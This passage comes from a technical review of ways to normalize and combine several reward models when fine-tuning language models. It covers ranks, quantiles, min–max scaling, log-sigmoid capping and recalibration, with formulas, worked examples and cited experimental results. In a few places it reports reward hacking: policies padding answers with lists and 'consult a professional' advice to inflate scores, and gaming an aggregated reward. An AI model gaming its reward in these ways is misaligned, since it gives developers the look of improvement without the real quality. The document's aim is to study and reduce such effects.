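These gains may not come from using correlations. When only one reward varies in a group, CorrGRPO's denominator is 1, which gives the same advantage as Dr. GRPO. More generally, CorrGRPO replaces GRPO's division by the spread of the total with division by a number that doesn't depend on the rewards' scales. The experiments don't include a Dr. GRPO run, so they can't separate the benefit of using correlations from that of dropping GRPO's division. Multiplying every reward by 10 also makes CorrGRPO's advantages 10 times as large, while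 GRPO's stay the same.

Adding CorrGRPO's denominator to GDPO lowered the seven-billion-parameter model's average slightly, from 48.9% to 48.2%. A large gain was unlikely, because GDPO has already normalized each reward and the new denominator only scales every advantage in the batch by the same factor.

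## Replace scores with ranks or quantiles

Dividing a reward model's scores by their spread keeps the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so one extreme score can still outweigh the other models' scores in the sum. Ranks and quantiles keep only the order of the scores. A developer can rank each response against the rest of its group or against a stored set of responses from the reference policy.

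Within a group of $G$ responses, the rank on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$u_k(x,y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\mathbf{1}\{r_k(x,y_j) < r_k(x,y_i)\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{r_k(x,y_j) = r_k(x,y_i)\}\Big),$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This is the share of the other responses that $y_i$ outscores, with half credit for ties.

The quantile transform takes three steps:

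1. Before training, sample $n$ responses $y'_1,\dots,y'_n$ to each prompt from the reference policy.
2. Score them with every reward model and store the scores.
3. In training, replace each new score with the fraction of stored scores that are no higher:

$$\hat q_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{r_k(x,y'_j)\le r_k(x,y)\}.$$

The combined reward is then $\sum_k w_k\,\hat q_k(x,y)$.

When Bradley-Terry scores will be added, the stored responses should answer the same prompt. If they came from many prompts, a poor answer to a prompt with a high offset could get a high percentile. *UC-MOA* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does rank against a dataset of many prompts, but for a different purpose. It builds a library of functions that each trade off the rewards differently, and labels each response with the function that gives it the highest percentile. Using percentiles makes functions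 with different units comparable. The model then learns to write in the style of each label.

### Ties and sampling error

The rule for ties matters most for pass-or-fail rewards. Suppose a share $p$ of the reference responses pass. The quantile formula above counts ties as wins, so a pass gets 1, a failure gets $1-p$, and the gap between them is $p$. If only 10% of the reference responses pass, a pass gets only 0.1 more than a failure. With half credit for ties, a pass gets $1-p/2$ and a failure gets $(1-p)/2$, so the gap is always 0.5. This makes half credit the safer choice when some rewards have few possible values. Breaking ties at random is worse than either rule because eight responses that all pass would get eight different ranks.

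A quantile $q$ estimated from $n$ stored responses has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. At the median, this is 0.125 for $n=16$ and 0.05 for $n=100$. Training depends on differences between responses, which are estimated more accurately when the responses have similar scores. If a share $d$ of reference responses scores between two responses, the standard error of their difference is $\sqrt{d(1-d)/n}$. For $d=0.1$, this is 0.075 for $n=16$ and 0.03 for $n=100$. The error cannot reverse the order of two responses under one reward model, because the higher-scoring response outscores at least as many stored ones. It can still change which response ranks higher after the quantiles from different reward models are added.

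### Why the unit drops out

Applying a strictly increasing function $m$ to every score leaves the ranks and quantiles unchanged. This is because $m(a)\le m(b)$ exactly when $a\le b$, so every comparison in the formulas gives the same result. The function can differ from prompt to prompt. Ranks and quantiles are therefore unaffected by a prompt's offset $C(x)$, a change of scale, or the logistic function that turns a score into a probability. Standardizing has a weaker version of this property. *MO-GRPO* proves that multiplying the raw scores by a positive number or adding a constant leaves per-group standardized scores unchanged.

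Quantiles also have the same distribution for every reward model. Let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of a reward model's scores for the reference policy's responses to one prompt, so that the exact quantile is $q=F(r)$. If the scores are continuous, then for any $t$ between 0 and 1 there is a largest score $s$ with $F(s)=t$, and $F(r)\le t$ exactly when $r\le s$. Therefore

$$P(q\le t) = P(r\le s) = F(s) = t,$$

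which is the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.289. With two reward models and equal nominal weights, both variance shares are one half on every prompt at the start of training.

### The marginal weight follows the density

Equal distributions do not mean constant marginal weights. Differentiating the sum gives

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial r_k} = w_k\, f_k(r_k),$$

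where $f_k$ is the density of the reference scores. A small improvement counts for a lot where many reference responses have similar scores and for little where they are rare. For normally distributed scores, the marginal weight is $e^{2}\approx 7.4$ times larger at the mean than two standard deviations away, and 90 times larger than three standard deviations away.

Quantiles are a poor fit for harmlessness. Suppose a response is average in helpfulness but two standard deviations below average in harmlessness. With equal nominal weights, a slight gain in helpfulness raises the combined reward 7.4 times as much as a gain in harmlessness of the same number of standard deviations. The response's harmlessness quantile is 0.023, so becoming more dangerous can lower that quantile by at most 0.023. For a response of average harmlessness, a drop of only 0.06 standard deviations lowers the quantile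 by the same amount.

One remedy is to map each quantile $q$ to the matching point of a standard normal distribution, $\Phi^{-1}(q)$. For normally distributed scores, this makes the marginal weight constant again, at $w_k/\sigma_k$, and the result still doesn't depend on the raw unit. But sixteen stored responses are too few to distinguish scores in the tails. If the top response is assigned the quantile $15.5/16$, the scale ends at about 1.9 standard deviations.

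### The running example

The table ranks the four responses from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), which gives the same advantages as the scale from 0 to 1.

| Response | Helpfulness rank | Harmlessness rank | Rank sum | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.82 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.82 |
| D | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1.63 |

The advantages match those from standardizing, because the scores on each quality happen to be evenly spaced. The methods differ when A's helpfulness rises from 6 to 16. Standardizing with the new statistics broke the tie between B and C, while the rank sums stay at 5, 6, 6 and 3. Leaving the ranks unchanged is right if the 16 is an error in the reward model, but if A really is that much more helpful, its advantage of 0 is too low.

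### InfAlign

In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) use quantiles with half credit for ties, a step they call calibration. To show the need for it, they used a helpfulness reward model to score 100 responses from the reference policy to each of ten prompts, then plotted the scores against their ranks. On most prompts the points lay far from a straight line, and the deviation differed from prompt to prompt. A single mean and standard deviation cannot correct such differences in shape. But accurate log-odds need not be evenly spread over the reference policy's responses, so the plot doesn't show that the reward model is wrong.

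The better argument for the method is that an average quantile is easy to interpret. A response's quantile is the probability that it outscores a random reference response, so the average quantile of the policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the reference policy, as judged by the reward model. By linearity, the average of a weighted sum of quantiles is the same weighted sum of win rates. With equal nominal weights, one percentage point of win rate in helpfulness counts as much as one in harmlessness.

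Balashankar and colleagues estimated quantiles from 100 stored responses per prompt. Their error bound implies a 95% probability that every estimated quantile for a prompt is within 0.14 of its true value. They trained PaLM 2 models with PPO on helpfulness, harmlessness and summarization, and had a larger model judge the results. The baselines included PPO on raw scores and three other methods that aim at a high win rate. Quantile rewards gave a better win rate for a given KL divergence on helpfulness and harmlessness, and matched the best baselines on summarization. They also did about as well as GRPO. Each run used only one reward model, so the results don't show how well quantiles balance several reward models.

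The same work also tests transforms of the quantile $q$. To protect against attackers who sample several responses and use the worst, it uses $-e^{-10q}$ as the reward, which raised the win rate of the worst of four responses by up to 5% over the best baseline. For normally distributed scores, this transform makes the marginal weight 16 times larger at two standard deviations below the mean than at the mean, so it reverses the neglect of dangerous responses described above. It looks promising for a harmlessness model in a sum, but its standard deviation is 0.20 instead of the quantile's 0.289, so the developer would have to rescale it before applying the weight.

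### QRPO

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use the uniform distribution to solve a different problem. Like MPO's baseline, their method needs the partition function $Z(x)$, the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference policy's responses, which is hard to estimate when $\beta$ is small. For normally distributed scores and $\beta=0.1$, they calculate that a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. With quantile rewards, no estimate is necessary:

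$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\big(e^{1/\beta}-1\big).$$

The policy can then learn from single responses, without the pairs that DPO needs. QRPO minimizes the squared difference between $q-\beta\log Z$ and $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. With $\beta=0.1$, $\beta\log Z$ is 0.77, so at the start of training a response becomes more likely only if its quantile is above 0.77.

The table shows results for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The first two columns give length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates after training on two datasets, and the last column gives the share of LeetCode tests passed. REBEL fits differences in reward between two responses, and SimPO is a variant of DPO that corrects for length.

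| Method | AlpacaEval, Magpie-Air data | AlpacaEval, UltraFeedback data | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.1% | 18.1% | 20.9% |
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 30.2% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 26.1% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 22.3% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 32.7% |

With a Mistral model, QRPO's lead almost disappeared. The methods in the table differ in their loss functions as well as their rewards, so the table is only weak evidence about quantiles as a normalization. The chat models with the best results on Magpie-Air used only one stored response per prompt, which makes the estimated quantile either 0 or 1. More stored responses helped steadily when the training responses came from the reference policy, but hardly at all when they came from a stronger model.

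A weighted sum of two quantiles is generally not uniform, so the formula for $Z$ no longer holds. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and $\beta=0.1$, the threshold stays at 0.77 if the two reward models always agree, because the sum is still uniform. If their scores are independent, the threshold is 0.68. If they rank responses in exactly opposite orders, every response has a sum of 0.5, so the threshold is 0.5. Using 0.77 in that case would push down the probability of every response, even though the probabilities must add up to 1.

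The developer can solve this by also ranking the weighted sum. They compute the sum for each stored response to the prompt, then replace a new response's sum with its quantile among the stored sums. If the scores are continuous, the result is uniformly distributed. This second ranking is an increasing function of the sum, so it doesn't change the exchange rate between the reward models. PPO and GRPO don't use $Z$, so they don't need the second ranking.

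### What ranks discard

Ranking exaggerates trivial differences in score. On the earlier prompt where harmlessness scores differed by at most 0.04, the rank sums for A, B, C and D are 5.5, 6.5, 5.5 and 2.5, with half credit for ties. C ties with A despite scoring 4 points lower on helpfulness. Per-group division has the same fault, as do quantiles when the reference scores are close together.

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) used a Bradley-Terry style reward and found that dropping GRPO's division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the diversity of the answers. Ranking stretches clustered scores in much the same way as that division, but setting a minimum denominator can't limit the stretching because ranking has no denominator.

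A developer can instead count nearly equal scores as ties. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (Cui, Zhu et al., 2026) shows that errors of at most $\eta$ in each score cannot change the order if all distinct scores are more than $2\eta$ apart, which suggests $2\eta$ as the tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.1, all four responses on that prompt would tie on harmlessness, so helpfulness would decide their order, while the ranks in the running example would stay the same. The tolerance is in raw units, so the developer has to set it separately for each reward model. Clustered scores are fairly common. In one of the paper's training runs without its correction, about 8.5% of groups had a spread below 15% of the overall standard deviation.

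Quantiles also saturate as the policy improves. Suppose its helpfulness scores rise by two reference standard deviations and keep their spread. With exact quantiles, the standard deviation of the helpfulness quantiles falls from 0.289 to 0.13. If the two rewards are uncorrelated and harmlessness hasn't changed, helpfulness then accounts for 17% of the variance in the summed reward, whereas frozen z-scores would keep it at 50%. If the quantiles are estimated from 16 stored responses, 58% of the policy's responses outscore all of them and tie at 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference policy between rounds of training, which restores the resolution but changes what a given quantile means.

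Ranks within the group never saturate, because each response is always compared with others from the current policy, but they depend on which other responses the policy happened to produce. Suppose the running example has a fifth response, E, with a helpfulness of 3 and a harmlessness of −0.8. B and C tied without E, but now their rank sums are 8 and 7, because E falls between them in helpfulness but not in harmlessness. This puts B ahead by 0.71 standard deviations of a rank. Standardizing within the group would also put B ahead, but only by 0.22.

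### Min–max scaling

Min–max scaling also maps each group's scores to the interval from 0 to 1, but keeps the proportions of the gaps:

$$\tilde r_k(x,y_i) = \frac{r_k(x,y_i)-\min_j r_k(x,y_j)}{\max_j r_k(x,y_j)-\min_j r_k(x,y_j)}.$$

The marginal weight is $w_k$ divided by the range, so it depends only on the responses with the highest and lowest scores. When A's helpfulness score rises to 16, the range grows from 6 to 16 and helpfulness loses 62% of its marginal weight. The sums for A to D change from 1, 1.33, 1.33 and 0.33 to 1, 0.92, 1.13 and 0.33, so C now leads alone and A moves ahead of B.

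Rewards scaled to the same range can still have different spreads. In a group of 16, normally distributed scores have an average range of 3.5 standard deviations, so scaling them to a range of 1 leaves a standard deviation of about 0.28. A pass-or-fail reward that half the responses earn has a standard deviation of 0.5, and so about three times the variance. A reward model whose scores have a long tail has even less influence than one with normally distributed scores.

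*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), from ByteDance, uses min–max scaling to train a model that arranges products and videos for shoppers. It scales four rewards, for clicks, orders, sales value and repeat purchases, and raises any result below 0.0001 to that value. It then raises each reward to the power of its weight and multiplies the results together. With four equal weights, scoring lowest on any one reward multiplies an arrangement's combined reward by $0.0001^{0.25}=0.1$, even when that score is only slightly below the others.

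### Comparisons with z-scores

Comparing ranks with per-group z-scores requires groups of more than two, because in a group of two the z-score depends only on which response scored higher, as *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) also shows.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made the most direct comparison of ranks with scores, using one reward model at a time. It replaced GRPO's advantages in each group of eight responses with evenly spaced values, from 2 for the best response to −2 for the worst. After equal numbers of training steps, GPT-5 preferred the rank-trained version of an eight-billion-parameter model to the GRPO-trained version in 52% to 61% of comparisons on summaries and 46% to 59% on chat. In most runs, training with ranks reached GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

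Some of that speed may come from larger updates. The mean squared advantage in *GOPO* is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

which is 1.71 for groups of eight, while GRPO's is 1. Both methods used the same learning rate, and the rank-trained policies also moved away from the reference policy faster. The choice of range for the ranks therefore acts like a change in the learning rate. *HumorGen* (2026), on training models to write humor, spaces its ranks from −1 to 1, which makes the standard deviation of its advantages 0.60 instead of 1. Standardizing the rank sum afterwards would remove this difference.

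Cui and colleagues found less benefit from ranks. They trained a small model to imitate GPT-5, with a reward model that learned alongside it. On an AI judge's scale, the small model scored 46.40 with standardized rewards, 46.69 with ranks and 46.63 with quantiles. It scored 47.36 when they enlarged the bigger gaps by raising the size of each standardized reward to the power 1.5 and keeping its sign. They attribute the difference to ranks and quantiles losing information about how far apart the rewards are.

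There is less evidence for several rewards. In *OneTrans-GSR*, the min–max method had the largest gains in orders and sales value, as scored by its own reward model, while GDPO had the largest gain in clicks. The min–max method also multiplies rewards where GDPO adds them, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the scaling. No published experiment seems to compare adding several learned reward models by rank, quantile and z-score with everything else equal. The closest is Bai and colleagues' creative-writing test, which used only one learned reward model. In that test, quantile-based normalization without whitening beat GDPO, but neither matched the untrained model.

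## Cap the scores around a reference response

Ranks discard the size of every gap between scores. A milder nonlinear transform keeps the gaps between poor responses and shrinks those between good ones. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response to each prompt, subtract its score, and take the logarithm of the logistic function:

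$$u_k(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

The combined reward is the sum $\sum_k u_k$. Each $u_k$ is just below 0 for a response that scores far above the reference, and almost equal to the raw score gap for one that scores far below it. The offset $C(x)$ cancels in this gap because the reference answers the same prompt.

### From a goal to a formula

The formula follows from a goal for the trained policy, which is to sample from the reference policy's responses, given that they are good. By Bayes' rule this target is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$. An exponent controls how strongly the policy favors good responses:

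$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

KL-penalized training leads to a policy proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$. The two agree when $R = \log P(\text{good}\mid x,y)$.

A Bradley-Terry model gives probabilities only for pairs of responses, so "good" has to be defined by comparison with another response. Wang and colleagues call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the reference. The probability of this is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, and its logarithm is the transform above.

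With several reward models, the goal is a response that is good on every property. If the judgments are independent given the prompt and response, the probabilities multiply and their logarithms add:

$$\log P(\text{good on all}\mid x,y) = \sum_k \log\sigma\big(r_k(x,y)-r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This assumption still allows helpful responses to be more harmful on average. It only requires the judgments of any one response to be independent. Near-duplicate reward models violate it. If two helpfulness models duplicate the same judgment and each give a probability of 0.8, the combined probability should be 0.8, but the product is 0.64, so the transform doesn't correct double counting.

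### How the marginal weight changes

Differentiating gives a marginal weight of $\sigma(r_k^{\text{ref}}-r_k)$, which falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises.

| Score relative to the reference | Transformed score | Marginal weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −4.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

With the cap, a harmlessness score far below the reference keeps nearly its full marginal weight, and only the top of the scale flattens. Quantiles, by contrast, reduce the marginal weight of dangerous responses.

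Suppose judges would prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw scores and $\beta=1$, training multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10. With transformed scores, the factor is 1.01. A reward model probably can't reliably tell two such responses apart, so the smaller factor seems safer.

The transform also changes how properties trade off. Wang and colleagues compare a response that beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both properties with one that does so with probabilities 0.45 and 0.99. The raw log-odds sum to 4.39 for both responses, so a raw sum treats them as equal. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a tie "profile aliasing". The products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so with transformed scores and $\beta=1$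 the balanced response gains a factor of 1.8. Even if the judgments aren't independent, the balanced response is more likely to be good on both properties, since its chance is at least 0.8 and the other response's is at most 0.45.

The four-response example is closer. The references are the group medians, 3 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness.

| Response | Helpfulness, transformed | Harmlessness, transformed | Sum | GRPO advantage |
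|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | −1.04 | −1.09 | 0.70 |
| B | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.91 | 0.85 |
| C | −1.31 | −0.44 | −1.75 | 0.13 |
| D | −3.05 | −0.80 | −3.85 | −1.67 |

B wins, whereas A won with raw scores. A's 2-point lead in helpfulness lies above the reference and is worth only 0.26, while B's 0.8-point lead in harmlessness is worth 0.44. Here the result does depend on the two judgments being independent. If they are, B's chance of being good on both is 0.40 and A's is 0.34. If they conflicted as much as the probabilities allow, B's chance would be 0.28 and A's would be 0.31, so A would win.

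Capped scores still need to be put on a common scale. Capping changed which response in the group ranked first, but helpfulness still has a 99% variance share because the gaps below its reference score remain large.

### Reference points in place of weights

Wang and colleagues add the transformed scores without weights and adjust the balance between rewards by changing the references. A reward with a low reference saturates early, so the policy then has more to gain from raising the others. In the next table, only the helpfulness reference changes, and the highest sum in each row is in bold.

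| Helpfulness reference | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.04 | −0.62 | **−0.56** | −1.49 |
| 3 | −1.09 | **−0.91** | −1.75 | −3.85 |
| 6 | **−1.73** | −2.73 | −4.46 | −6.80 |

With a reference of 0, even D is helpful enough half the time, so the most harmless response wins. With a reference of 6, every response except A falls short, so the most helpful one wins.

Setting a reference gives a developer less control than setting a weight. Raising the reference by one unit multiplies the marginal weight by almost 2.72 for a response well above it, but barely changes the marginal weight for a response well below it, where it is already close to 1. Suppose a developer wants one point of harmlessness to count for much more than one point of helpfulness, even in a response that is both useless and dangerous. With references alone, they would have to set the helpfulness reference well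 below that response's score, and helpfulness would then count for almost nothing in better responses too. A developer who still wants to reward helpfulness has to add a nominal weight. A weight of 2 squares the probability, which is equivalent to requiring two independent judges to approve, although Wang and colleagues see no clear interpretation for a nominal weight.

The reference should be a response that the policy can realistically match. If its score is too high, nearly every score lies on the straight part of the curve and the sum behaves like a raw sum. If its score is too low, responses approach the cap early in training and further improvement adds little reward. For harmlessness, a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that" is a natural choice. Helpfulness has no such response, so Wang and colleagues used two small networks to predict a high percentile of the starting model's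 scores on each prompt, and took that as the reference score.

How much the cap restrains training also depends on the algorithm. Suppose every score in the example rises by 5 while the references stay fixed. The standard deviation of the sums drops from 1.17 to 0.05, so in PPO without advantage normalization, the KL penalty would largely determine the update. GRPO divides by that 0.05, which makes the update as large as before. This preserves the new trade-off between the properties but removes most of the cap's restraint on training.

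### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested the transform on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with about 43,000 comparisons for each property. They used half of each training set to train two T5 reward models, each with 220 million parameters, and the other half for the alignment step. They trained the policy, a small PaLM 2 model, with PPO for 20,000 steps at a range of KL penalties. To judge the results, they used a much larger T5 reward model, which the policy never trained against, and, separately, a prompted PaLM 2 model.

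In training on one reward at a time, transformed scores gave higher win rates than raw scores at every KL divergence, according to both judges. The helpfulness reference was the 85th percentile. Policies trained on transformed scores also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, which are easy ways to raise reward scores.

In the combined test, a response succeeded if it beat the starting model's median on both properties. The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, with the weight on helpfulness varied from 0.1 to 0.9. The best weight was 0.5 when choosing the best of up to 191 sampled responses and 0.6 for PPO. The transformed sum did better than the baseline in both settings. It used medians as references when choosing among samples and raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for PPO.

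The sweep makes this a stronger comparison than most in this area. With two reward models, rescaling either one only changes the ratio of the weights. The sweep covered ratios from 1:9 to 9:1, so a mismatch of units is unlikely to explain the gain, which must come mostly from the shape of the curve. At low KL divergence, and when selecting among samples, there was little reward hacking to prevent, so the gain there probably reflects better-balanced responses. The gap widened at high divergence, where the raw-score policies got worse. The measure of success does favor the transform, because the formula is derived from the same goal. A developer willing to trade one property for another might see a smaller benefit.

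An ablation on helpfulness tested centering and the log-sigmoid separately. Centering alone made no difference, as expected from the algebra for a linear reward. The log-sigmoid alone, with zero as the reference on every prompt, did worse than raw scores. Without centering, the arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores determines which prompts the policy learns from. A response that only equals its proper reference has a marginal weight of 0.007 if the offset is 5, and 0.993 if it is −5.

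### Sigmoids and other curves

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm and use $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, averaged over one or more references, so the reward lies between 0 and 1. They trained Gemma2-2B for one epoch with PPO and a single reward model. An AI judge then compared the resulting models with the starting model, and the win rates are corrected for length.

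| Transform of the reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipping one standard deviation from the mean | 0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th percentile as reference | 47.6% |
| Running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, ten references | 70.8% |

Figures near zero mean training ruined the policy, which happened with a weak KL penalty of 0.005 and no early stopping. The sigmoid mainly lengthened the period in which checkpoints were good and barely improved the best one. Its advantage was also smaller under GRPO. For Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rate was about 0.62 with the sigmoid and 0.52 without, while for a Qwen3 model raw scores finished slightly ahead. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference between PPO and GRPO to PPO's value network, which predicts very large rewards poorly.

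All of these runs used a single reward, and the sigmoid looks less suitable for a sum of rewards. Its marginal weight is $\sigma(d)\,(1-\sigma(d))$, where $d$ is the score minus the reference score, so the weight approaches zero for very low scores as well as very high ones. The sum of two sigmoids is the expected number of properties on which a response beats the reference, so a response with probabilities of 0.99 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness ties with one that has 0.5 for each. The sum of log-sigmoids instead ranks them by their chance of being good on both, which is 0.01 for the first and 0.25 for the second. In the running example, summing sigmoids puts A back ahead of B, by 1.31 to 1.28.

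Economists have their own reasons for diminishing returns. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, borrow from the Inada conditions, under which each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. With a threshold $\tau$, a penalty factor $c$, and their preferred curvature, the transform is

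$$\mathrm{IRT}(r) = \begin{cases}\ln(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau,\\ c\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

With $c=2$, the marginal weight is 2 anywhere below the threshold and 0.33 two units above it. The logarithm never levels off completely, so this curve weakens the incentive to raise high scores further but doesn't cap them.

They trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on the same Anthropic data, with the transformed harmlessness score plus the raw helpfulness score as the reward. A larger Gemma model compared its responses with those of a policy trained on the plain sum. The transformed version won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that weren't ties (55% were ties) and 52% of those for helpfulness. The baseline weighted the two scores equally and they tried no other weights, so a heavier weight on harmlessness might have achieved some of this improvement.

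Their ablation supports this. With ties counted as half a win, the full transform scored 0.61 for harmlessness and 0.52 for helpfulness. Removing the logarithm but keeping the double penalty below the threshold gave 0.57 and 0.59, so the logarithm's diminishing returns added little on balance. Removing the double penalty instead cut helpfulness to 0.27 because the policy gave evasive answers. This is odd, since the change weakens the harmlessness reward.

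The threshold was 0 on every prompt, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues consider more principled than a reference that depends on the prompt. For Bradley-Terry scores, a prompt-dependent reference seems more principled. The threshold of 0 may have worked because these reward models had small offsets.

The best curve differed across experiments from 2026. In a pilot for *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a larger model estimated the probability that it had written a given answer itself, and a small model learned from that estimate. Under GRPO, accuracy on mathematics and code rose by an average of 13.3 points when the reward was the log-probability (the log-sigmoid), 9.3 with the log-odds (the raw score), 9.0 with the probability (the sigmoid) and 7.3 with a yes-or-no verdict (a threshold). The log-sigmoid beat the sigmoid, the reverse of what Fu and colleagues found, although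 the pilot used one random seed and the standard errors were about 2 points. In *SHIFT* (2026), on video generation, a sigmoid saturated and stalled training, so the final method uses raw log-odds and clips the advantages. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) favors the plain probability among four transforms of a discriminator's output, partly because it is the only bounded one.

To design molecules, *C-MORAL* (2026) combines several rewards using a geometric mean or a smooth version of the minimum. It avoids the weighted sum because a model can maximize an easy property while violating another. A geometric mean of probabilities ranks responses exactly as a sum of log-sigmoids does.

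### Check the unit before applying the cap

All of these curves depend on the size of a raw unit. Under the log-sigmoid, a score gap of 2.20 means that 90% of judges would agree. Multiplying the harmlessness scores in the example by ten changes the sums for A to D to −6.05, −0.44, −1.32 and −5.18, and A drops from second place to last. Besides changing the weight of the reward, scale also changes its shape, from almost a straight line with a slope of one half when the scores are very small to a curve where only shortfalls below the reference matter when they are very large.

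Raw reward scores are often on the wrong scale. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped 30% of the labels in four preference datasets, and the reward models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, but their predicted probabilities moved toward one half. In principle, this flipping reduces 90% agreement to 66% and shrinks the matching score gap from 2.20 to 0.66. Two reward models can therefore rank responses similarly while the cap affects one far more than the other. On one dataset, the average error of the predicted probabilities was 0.183 with the original labels and 0.086 with the flipped ones, which suggests that the original model was overconfident.

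Standardizing first removes the dependence on the unit. In the running example, the sums become −1.81, −0.99, −1.17 and −2.52, so B wins instead of tying with C. But the transformed scores lose their meaning as probabilities. A response one standard deviation above the reference originally had a 90% chance of being preferred for helpfulness and a 61% chance for harmlessness. After standardizing, both figures become 73%. The sum still rewards balance, but it is no longer the log-probability that judges would approve of both properties.

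*CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried this order with three general-purpose reward models, as a baseline for predicting human preferences. Standardizing and then applying the log-sigmoid was 56.6% accurate on one dataset and 59.5% on another, compared with 56.5% and 58.9% for a plain average of the standardized scores. The best single model did better, at 60.4% and 60.2%. These results are weak evidence about helpfulness and harmlessness rewards, because all three models judged overall quality and the reference was one median for all prompts.

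Temperature scaling is a better first step where held-out human comparisons exist. It divides each score gap $d$ by a temperature $T_k$, fitted separately for each reward model so that the predicted probabilities match people's choices. If people prefer the higher-scored response only 70% of the time on pairs with a gap of 2.2, the temperature is about 2.6. Multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies the fitted temperature by ten, so the rescaled reward stays the same and keeps its probabilistic meaning. A developer can then repeat the earlier check on held-out pairs, counting every pair in both orders as *RewardUQ* (2026) does.

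A single temperature cannot correct errors that vary along the scale. In experiments by Fu and colleagues, the reward model's predicted preferences tracked the judge's up to a probability of about 0.8 and became unreliable above that. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) describes both temperature scaling and isotonic regression for models that grade reasoning steps. Isotonic regression can fit any increasing relationship, but the fitted curve is a step function, so the marginal weight is zero on every step and a developer would have to smooth the curve before using it as a reward. Length bonuses and rating scales have no comparisons to fit, so standardizing is the practical choice for them.

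## Set the weights and the KL coefficient after normalizing

Normalizing changes the unit that each weight multiplies, so the old weights no longer produce the same trade-offs. In the running example, both weights stayed at 1, but standardizing raised the value of a point of harmlessness from one point of helpfulness to five. The KL coefficient $\beta$ also needs retuning, because it balances the KL penalty against a combined reward whose scale has changed.

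### What a weight means in each unit

The ratio of two weights determines how much of one reward makes up for a loss in the other. The table shows what a weight of 2 on helpfulness and 1 on harmlessness means in different units.

| Unit | A gain in helpfulness of | offsets a loss in harmlessness of |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (calibrated Bradley-Terry scores) | 1 unit, which multiplies the odds of being preferred by 2.7 | 2 units, which divide the odds by 7.4 |
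| One fixed standard deviation per reward model | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
| Standard deviation within the group | 1 standard deviation on that prompt | 2 standard deviations on that prompt |
| Quantile | 1 percentile point | 2 percentile points |
| Log-sigmoid | a 10% rise in the probability of beating the reference | a 17% fall in that probability |

Percentile points are probably the easiest unit to explain to the people setting priorities, because an average quantile is a win rate. Log-odds are more informative about how people judge the responses, but only if the scores pass the calibration check. A standard deviation is harder to interpret because its size in raw points depends on the policy and the prompts.

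### Convert the old weights

If someone tuned the old weights on raw scores, those weights contain information worth keeping. To preserve the exchange rate, multiply each weight by whatever the normalization divides by:

$$w_k^{\text{new}} = w_k^{\text{old}}\,\sigma_k, \qquad \text{because} \qquad w_k^{\text{old}}\,\sigma_k\cdot\frac{r_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k} = w_k^{\text{old}}\,(r_k-\mu_k).$$

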